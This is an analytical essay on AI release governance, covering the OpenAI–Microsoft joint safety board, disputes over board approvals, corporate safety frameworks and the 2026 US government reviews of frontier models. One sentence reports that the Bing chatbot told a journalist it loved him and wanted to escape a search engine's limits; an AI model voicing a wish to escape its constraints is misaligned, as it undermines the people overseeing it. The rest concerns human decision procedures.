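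### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, according to a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald.

Staff at OpenAI and Microsoft at first disagreed about which model the new Bing used. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this to the Times, but Microsoft later confirmed it, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, which summarised a 2026 New Yorker investigation.

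The same article says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, though more junior staff may have given the advice.

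Shaw withdrew his denial after the Times published its story in June 2024. He said Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them later. Microsoft therefore accepts that it started the tests without the board's approval. The claim that OpenAI had advised against the test still rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

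A small test can give reviewers an early warning. In February 2023 the Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the limits of a search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have come across the chatbot months earlier. Their conversations could have been useful to the Deployment Safety Board, but only if its members knew about the test.

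The test also shows that a veto has little effect if nobody enforces it. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft ran Bing, so Microsoft could start the test without OpenAI's help. When a company ignores CFIUS, the President can order it to sell what it bought. If Hilton is right, OpenAI did very little in response to the test. It could have complained or gone to court, but that would have meant acting against a major investor that also supplied its computing power.

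### Two disputes inside OpenAI

In late 2022, Sam Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel, presumably the Deployment Safety Board, had approved features of a forthcoming model, presumably GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributes this account to Ronan Farrow, who reported the story for the New Yorker.

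The other dispute came up in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

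Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she testified under oath. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled her, because the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins.

People could have honestly disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, because the companies' published description covers a model's "first release or downstream deployment" but does not explain when an updated model counts as a new one. Whoever decides that can keep a model from reaching the committee, so its members can't veto the release. The United States similarly prevented a vote at the WTO by blocking a meeting's agenda.

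Microsoft has since written a more precise rule for its own models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires staff to run a first round of tests on a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Staff must also repeat these tests at least every six months on the models the framework covers. A numerical cut-off leaves less to argue about, but it can miss dangerous changes because a little retraining can remove a model's safeguards. The framework partly addresses this by requiring another in-depth assessment if a deployed model's risks change materially.

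Toner discovered the missing approvals only because she asked for the paperwork. Before the Challenger launch, the director of NASA's Marshall centre heard that Thiokol's concerns had been settled but did not find out how. A company director who is told that "the safety board approved it" is in much the same position unless she can see what the board approved and on what conditions.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and they did so in November 2023, stating that Sam Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. He soon returned to the job after staff protested. A month later, OpenAI published rules that gave the directors a more limited power over individual releases.

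### Whether the joint board still exists

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report describes the partnership with OpenAI without mentioning the board, and OpenAI left the board out of a description of its safety bodies in early 2025. Microsoft's 2026 framework doesn't mention it either, but this is weaker evidence because the framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself.

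Neither company seems to have announced that the board has closed. It may have lapsed as the companies became more independent of each other, or it may still meet under a private agreement. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft cannot tell whether both companies had to approve it.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's procedure has separate steps for advice, decision and oversight. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the process set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It reads two reports on each model, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities and one on the safeguards and the evidence that they work. OpenAI explained when it revised the framework in 2025 that the group then judges how much risk remains and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

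OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. Under the original version of the company's safety plan, from December 2023, the board of directors could reverse that decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model even if the executives had judged it safe.

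In May 2024 OpenAI's directors formed a Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved any safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. In 2026 the company published another document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

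Nobody in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a veto, so its review is not a consensus procedure. Advisers who cannot block a release may find it easier to object, as Bryan O'Connor did at NASA. But the group's members work for the executives they advise, and OpenAI does not normally publish their disagreements.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology entrepreneur; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with expertise in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. All four also sat on the company's board, so heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how the committee could be independent. The committee is probably more independent of the executives than the advisory group is, but its members are still responsible for the company's business as well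 as its safety.

OpenAI's account of the committee's powers does not include a voting rule. The rule matters because a model that the executives have approved is released unless the committee can agree to delay it.

Suppose four members judge models independently, and each is as accurate as the five hypothetical reviewers described earlier, so that each would delay 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The results are as follows.

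| Votes needed to delay a release | Unsafe models delayed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 97% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 48% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 13% | 0.01% |

If the committee had to agree unanimously on a delay, it would miss most unsafe models. With a majority rule, which requires three of the four votes, it would catch about half. Letting any two members order a delay looks much better on these figures, especially as a delay is easier to reverse than a release. But the members probably rely on the same reports from OpenAI's staff, so the choice of rule would matter less than the table suggests.

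The quality of those reports depends partly on how much time the testers have. In spring 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests on the model GPT-4o to meet the May launch date that the company's leaders had chosen. Three anonymous sources told reporters, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

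By then, the directors could already reverse a release decision, but they would have had no bad result to act on if rushed tests had missed a problem. Setting the launch date first also shifts the burden of proof, as happened at NASA. A tester who needs another two weeks has to justify delaying a launch that everyone else is preparing for.

### How Microsoft decides

Under its 2026 framework, Microsoft rates each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Staff may release a model rated low or medium, with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and protections that bring its rating down to medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

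Staff then write a recommendation, in which they must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's additional benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can release it securely. The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also check that staff prepared the recommendation in good faith.

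This rule is clearer than many companies' rules, but it does not specify who the officers are or what happens if they disagree. In 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice-president for AI, chaired the company's Responsible AI Council, a group of senior leaders that handled difficult questions. If the same two people made release decisions, they could deadlock, and Scott would be judging the safety of work he was responsible for advancing.

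Microsoft audits the framework internally, and its board of directors oversees it. The framework doesn't give the directors a specific power to delay a model, although a board can normally overrule executives. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. That helps an engineer whose manager has dropped her objection, if whoever receives the report can act on it before the release.

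### What twelve companies commit to

OpenAI and Microsoft are unusual in publishing even this much about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the safety policies of twelve AI developers. It scores each policy against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasons for every score.

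The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would have scored 75%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

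Stelling and colleagues found that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Most companies described important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". An outsider could not predict from such wording what a company would do after a bad test result, or prove later that it had broken a promise. OpenAI's term "leadership" is mildly vague too, because it could mean one person or several people who disagree.

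Independent oversight was also weak. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to managing risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for briefly mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether staff had followed the release procedure.

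The scores measure what companies have written down. A developer might have a strict chief risk officer whom it never mentions, or describe one in detail and then ignore her. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that scoring is subjective. They also work at SaferAI and based their criteria on a model of risk management from earlier research, so a company with a different approach could score badly without being less safe. Still, written rules matter more for who can stop a release than for most safety practices, because an unwritten veto is easy to ignore when a launch is close.

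Some companies also measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. Microsoft's 2026 framework similarly lets staff consider how much a model adds to the tools already available. This is reasonable for a single decision, since blocking a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is on sale elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious developer can gradually raise the level of risk they all accept.

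The law may discourage companies from being more specific about who must approve a release. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company writes that three named people must all approve a release, a regulator can check whether they did, whereas a promise to consult "appropriate" leaders is much harder to break.

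### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed an agreement with President Trump that addresses some of these gaps. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
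2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The second and fourth layers would be a real change for companies that had no internal audit of their safety procedures. Directors would also get reports from several sources, so it would be harder for a chief executive to control what they heard. If OpenAI had worked this way in 2022, Toner might have learned about the missing approvals without having to ask for the documents.

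But the commitment is about oversight in general. Mascellino mentions no voting rule and no power to delay a release, which OpenAI's committee already has. A committee could receive an auditor's warning and ask the executives to deal with it, but the launch could still go ahead in the meantime.

"Independent" could also mean different things at different companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Even an honest committee member there could know that she keeps her seat only as long as he wants her to.

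The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. Microsoft was not among the six signatories.

### Whether any of them has stopped a release

Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the Deployment Safety Board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He strongly criticizes the industry and thinks advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe, so he may have a low opinion of any procedure that lets models through. But he worked at OpenAI, and neither the India test nor the launch of GPT-4o suggests that he was wrong. The Safety and Security Committee reportedly reviewed OpenAI's o1 model before its 2024 release, with no sign of a delay. When OpenAI and Anthropic restricted new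 models in June 2026, the pressure came from the government.

The lack of known refusals is weaker evidence than it seems. A committee that refuses one model in ten on average would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time. A committee can also have an effect without refusing anything, because developers may fix a problem before the review or withdraw a model that they expect to fail. At CFIUS, companies abandoned more deals after the committee raised concerns than the President prohibited. An AI company has much less reason to disclose an abandoned model than those companies had to disclose an abandoned deal.

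Outsiders mostly see evidence about the models that passed. OpenAI publishes a system card, a document describing a model's test results and safeguards, with each major release, but a model that is never released may not get one. The cards are useful for judging the model, but they do not normally show who objected, what the committee asked for or whether the launch date moved.

Most of what is known about the Deployment Safety Board's disputes came from former employees, journalists and a lawsuit, years after the decisions and too late to affect the releases. These accounts also give a biased picture, because people rarely leak details of a review that worked. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential but still publishes how many it investigated and how many the companies withdrew. An AI company could publish how many models its committee reviewed, delayed or sent back for more tests each year,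 without revealing anything about how to misuse them.

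## The US government's reviews of AI models in 2026

In June 2026 US officials twice held back frontier models that their developers wanted to sell. No company committee seems to have done this. The Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch at the request of two White House offices. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days before the first episode, but it gave nobody the power to approve or refuse a release. In practice, any of several officials could delay a release, and a developer's treatment seems to have depended mostly on which official acted first.

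### The signing that Trump cancelled

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. One official said that Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, so Sacks's call may not have been the only reason for the cancellation.

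Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. By then Sacks had left his daily role in the White House to join an outside council of science advisers. He didn't need a vote to influence the order, because only Trump could sign it and Trump took his call.

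Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. The final order cut this to 30 days, which EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* calls the most significant change. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow their releases. The objectors seem to have won a concession, though somebody else in the White House may also have wanted the shorter period.

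The shorter window also reduces the testers' workload. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would be testing about six models at once with a 90-day review and about two with a 30-day review, though each model would get a third of the time.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a government response could be. They worried more that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, so that policy depended on whoever had last spoken to the President. Frazier had earlier proposed a similar review and was presumably disappointed, but the cancellation supports the complaint. Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and how compulsory the reviews should be, and phone calls in a single morning overturned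 whatever they had agreed.

### What the signed order assigns to whom

The Federal Register published the final text, Order 14409, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order divides the work on frontier models among several agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and is part of the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The national cyber director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

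| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which models count as "covered" | NSA director | National cyber director, President's science adviser, CISA director, others in the Defense Department as appropriate |
| Design a voluntary framework for reviews | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | White House chief of staff (through the cyber director), science adviser, Commerce |
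| Choose partners for early access | Developers together with the government | Nobody named |
| Approve or refuse a release | Nobody | Nobody |

The first row is the only one in which one person decides. Agencies must develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must first consult the officials in the table but can decide against all of them.

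The meaning of "such a determination" isn't entirely clear. The preceding sentence is about the threshold, so the director's role may be limited to setting it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, interprets the order more broadly, as letting the director determine whether each model qualifies. Another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model is covered, but doesn't specify an office. If the director only sets the threshold, two agencies could disagree about a borderline model, and the order would not settle the disagreement.

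The decision on coverage matters because reviewers never see a model that falls below the threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem in deciding whether an updated model had to go to their joint safety board. The government's reviews have the added difficulty that the test is classified, so a developer can't check the threshold in advance or dispute it in public.

Three departments share the job of designing the framework, and the order has no rule for what happens if they disagree. It set a deadline of 1 August, 60 days away, but no default outcome if they missed it. Any of the three could perhaps have held up the framework, at the risk that Trump would lose patience.

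The order's implied default for the models themselves is release. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer chooses the release date and doesn't need an official's approval to go ahead. If an agency finds a serious problem on the twenty-ninth day, the order gives it no way to stop the release. The agency would have to persuade the developer to wait, take the problem to the President, or find a power in another law.

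Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This prevents officials from using the section as a source of such a power, but does not take away powers they already have. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to each department, including Commerce's control over exports.

### Rivals for the testing job

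When Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models before release under agreements with leading developers, and it published some of its findings. The order gave the main tasks to other agencies. The designers of the framework must consult Commerce, but the NSA director isn't required to consult it about coverage.

Within about a week, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. This account comes from the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprinted a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping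 CAISI and giving it more resources. Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in evaluating models, and both got what they wanted from the order. They then fell out. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

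The two men already agreed that the models were dangerous enough to need attention but disagreed about who should be in charge, so better test results would not have settled the dispute. On a committee with a consensus rule, members in this position can easily become hold-outs, since each can present a dispute over authority as a concern about safety.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

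On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two leading models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. Anthropic disputed the order but had to comply, whereas it could have declined the voluntary reviews.

Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, and Axios mentions no other signature. Other officials were involved less formally. Amazon had taken its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. An unnamed senior official later praised Lutnick for "fixing a problem". Lutnick may well have cleared the letter with Trump or other departments first, but nothing in Order 14409 required him to get the agreement of the Treasury, the NSA or the cyber director before using his department's own powers.

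After 12 June, the letter meant that Anthropic needed Commerce's permission to offer its models to foreign customers, which it had previously been free to do unless somebody stopped it. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming a licensing regime, Axios described the controls as in effect a licensing regime that might later reach other developers. The White House could reply that section 3(c) of the order limits only the voluntary framework. That reading is probably correct, and it means that the order's assurance was worth much less to developers than it seemed.

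Other agencies also had no obvious way to contest the letter. The appeal process for export licences starts when a company applies for one, so a department that opposed a new control could not use it to object and would have had to go to Trump.

After the letter, it was unclear whom Anthropic had to satisfy. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, held technical meetings in Washington, and Cairncross held others. Lutnick meanwhile led talks on wider access to advanced models at the G7 summit in France. Commerce later lifted the controls. A department that can impose a restriction alone can presumably lift it alone, so Anthropic's surest way to get the controls lifted was probably to convince Lutnick, or to persuade Trump to overrule him.

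An official with legal authority who acts alone can respond within days, which is an advantage if Amazon's concerns were justified. A committee that included both Bessent and Cairncross might have spent those days arguing over which of them should lead. But because the official acted alone, nobody else had to check whether a ban on foreign users was the right remedy. The ban affected every customer, including Americans, and a second department with a right to object might have noticed that this was likely.

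### GPT-5.6 and the permission that nobody granted

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the government since before Anthropic's withdrawal. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government had intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

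Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken to Lutnick the day before that report. A source familiar with the situation said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. This is the closest the reporting comes to describing a collective decision rule. If this were a rule, it would require unanimity rather than consensus, because any office could hold up the release by saying nothing.

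But the source described what one secretary wanted, and "relevant" is vague. Order 14409's section on frontier models involves at least six bodies: the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the cyber director's office, the science office and Commerce. If each were as accurate as the hypothetical reviewers described earlier, it would approve 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. Requiring approval from only the two offices that made the request would let through 81% of safe models and 16% of unsafe ones. Requiring it from all six would lower those figures to 53% and 0.4%. Whoever decides which offices are relevant would therefore have more influence over the result than most of the offices.

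These figures assume that each body does its own tests, which seems unlikely. CAISI did the further testing of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. If the other offices relied on CAISI's results, their approvals added little evidence, and asking more offices would mainly have created more opportunities for delay.

OpenAI announced the limited launch on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. OpenAI described the government's role in softer terms, saying that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. The two accounts differ in practice only if OpenAI would have kept a customer that officials objected to.

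Reviewing customers one by one gives divided officials more room to agree, because an office that distrusts a particular company can object to it without stopping the preview. But it also gives officials influence over which businesses get a powerful new tool first. Roytburg and Nolan cite critics who worried about discrimination because there were no published criteria and no way to appeal.

In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release. A source told Axios that the administration had given it the "green light" after more tests and meetings. In *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, Axios also quoted a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

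The denial is accurate as a statement about Order 14409. OpenAI also called its decision voluntary, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Still, a company can have good reasons to wait for permission it does not legally need. Suppose a short delay would cost OpenAI $50 million and an export control order like Anthropic's would cost it $1 billion. OpenAI should then agree to the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than five percentage points. It could reasonably have thought so two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

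This can work even if the office making the request has no power of its own. Neither of the two White House offices could have imposed export controls, but OpenAI could not know whether Lutnick would act if it turned them down, so it had reason to take seriously a request from any official who might influence him. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who had called the government's use of its existing powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

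### The framework that the White House kept secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which is based on accounts from people who attended White House briefings. The review can last 30 days before a release. During that time, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so that the tests would apply to something close to the final product.

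Various officials take part in the review, and no office or agency runs it alone. They could decide by consensus or by majority vote, or each office could send its comments to the developer without anyone combining them. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce managed the reviews and that officials had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So Commerce apparently coordinates work that the order had mostly given to others. Coordinating a review doesn't mean deciding its outcome, but a coordinator who sets the timetable and summarises the findings can influence it a lot.

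Axios's sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This gives the NSA director, or whoever applies the definition, wide discretion. It also makes disagreement more likely, because two offices can reach different conclusions from the same results about whether a model is covered.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict these models once they are released. One would expect almost the reverse, since nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. One practical reason for the exclusion is that many of the strongest open models come from China, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to a voluntary American review. That doesn't explain why an American company planning to publish the weights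 of a frontier model should face less scrutiny than one that keeps them on its own servers.

Secrecy also makes it hard to find out whether the reviews have any effect. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. The week before, Altman had said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". A developer whose model did badly in a review would have less reason to mention it. If officials privately asked a company to drop a model and the company agreed, the public record would show no sign of the model.

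Some of this could reasonably stay secret, because a published list of tests would help a developer train a model to pass them, and detailed results could show attackers what a model is good at. Neither reason applies to the names of the offices that take part, the number that must agree, or what happens after 30 days. CFIUS handles equally sensitive information, but its membership, its deadlines and its rule for sending unresolved cases to the President are public. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House to ask for the framework, linked the framework's secrecy to the administration's wider failure to disclose its internal discussions.

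### A task force with a chair

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. Neither the chair nor any vice-chair comes from Commerce or the Treasury, the departments that were most prominent in June's dispute with Anthropic.

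The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to report to Trump. At that meeting the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the council of science advisers on which Sacks sits, and according to Clayton, Sacks will lead it. Sacks, whose phone call helped stop the first version of the order, will therefore be responsible for much of the evidence behind the next recommendations.

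Clayton divided the other work among the vice-chairs. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross were to lead a group on the accord that six companies had signed in September, under which committees of their own directors oversee safety. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

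The administration now has a body with a chair, members and a deadline, which the June reviews lacked, but its job is to make recommendations. Published descriptions of its work mention no power to approve or stop a model, or to settle a dispute between two departments reviewing one. Clayton could still do some of this informally, because he has access to Trump and is used to coordinating intelligence agencies that do not always agree. Curi reports that officials expect him to bring the same cohesion to AI policy.

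He would face plenty of disagreement. Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael is also designing the system through which developers will warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. He may do this well, since a sceptic about regulation can still want early warnings, which are useful to the Pentagon. But if he sets a high threshold for what companies must report, officials who favour more oversight will have less evidence to work with.

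Kupor defended the lack of fixed rules by saying that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost at once. He also suggested that the work might be divided among several federal agencies. His first point is a fair objection to writing a particular test or threshold into law. It is a much weaker objection to a rule about who decides, which doesn't need to change whenever models improve. CFIUS, for example, has handled disagreements under the same order since 2008.

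### Whom the testing centre answers to

CAISI, the government's main tester of AI models, has become less independent. In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to an office of the White House. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously, to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

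A former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director in April, and the White House made him leave within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre still does not publish its reports, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Some people welcome the closer connection with the White House because it could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, and a tester is not much use if nobody in power listens to it. But officials who want a model released or stopped could influence the findings before anybody else sees them. After the Columbia accident, NASA guarded against this kind of influence by separating its technical authorities from the programmes they check. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one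 in one way, because it is harder to establish who asked for a finding to be changed.

It also weakens any protection that comes from having several agencies approve a model. If CAISI's report reaches Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA only after a White House office has shaped it, their separate approvals could all reflect that office's opinion. The NSA's classified tests might provide an independent check, at least on cyberattacks, if its staff draw their own conclusions.

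Kupor told CNBC that the government would not simply take developers' word that they had done their safety work, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' directors and that officials could check compliance. Auditors would help a small agency cover more models. But the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, so the government would still need its own testers to settle disputes between auditors and developers.

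The people in charge also keep changing. Cairncross, whose office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, lost his job in November. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, succeeded him, and Stephen Miller had by then become chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On 25 November the White House announced that it would move its cyber policy teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Without a published procedure that gives new officials their predecessors' powers and duties, a developer that had learned in June whose opinion mattered would have to find out again.

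### Consensus, separate vetoes or the first to act

The reviews do not look much like a consensus procedure. A body that decides by consensus needs a known membership and a way for members to object, so that everyone can tell whether it has agreed. Order 14409 creates no such body for releases. The best evidence for a consensus rule is that Lutnick reportedly wanted approval from every relevant part of the government. But two weeks earlier he had restricted Anthropic's models, and no published rule required him to get the same approval.

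The reviews are better described as a set of separate vetoes than as a consensus rule. At least three offices could each hold up a release. Commerce could use export controls, and the two White House offices could make requests that a cautious developer would accept. A developer that wants to avoid trouble has to make sure none of them objects, so for the developer the result is close to consensus. But the officials don't have to answer each other's objections. Each can deal with the developer alone, and they may ask for conflicting conditions.

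The vetoes also differ in strength. Commerce's controls were binding. A White House office could only make a request, though Commerce's recent action made that request more persuasive. The NSA director can decide that a model is covered, but this only brings it into a voluntary process. Bessent had no formal role in testing but received Amazon's complaint. Trump could overrule any of them.

Nobody had set an order in which these officials should act, so whoever acted first largely determined how a case was handled. According to Axios' source, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos had similar abilities. Lutnick acted first against Anthropic, using a legal power, and its customers lost access to two models. The White House offices acted first in OpenAI's case, using a request, which led to a preview for selected customers and a full launch the next month.

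There are only two cases, and other factors could also explain the difference between them. Anthropic had already released its models, while OpenAI had approached the government before its launch, when a limited release was still an easy option. The administration also had a long-running feud with Anthropic. The order in which officials acted probably explains part of the difference, but OpenAI would not necessarily have faced export controls if Lutnick had acted first.

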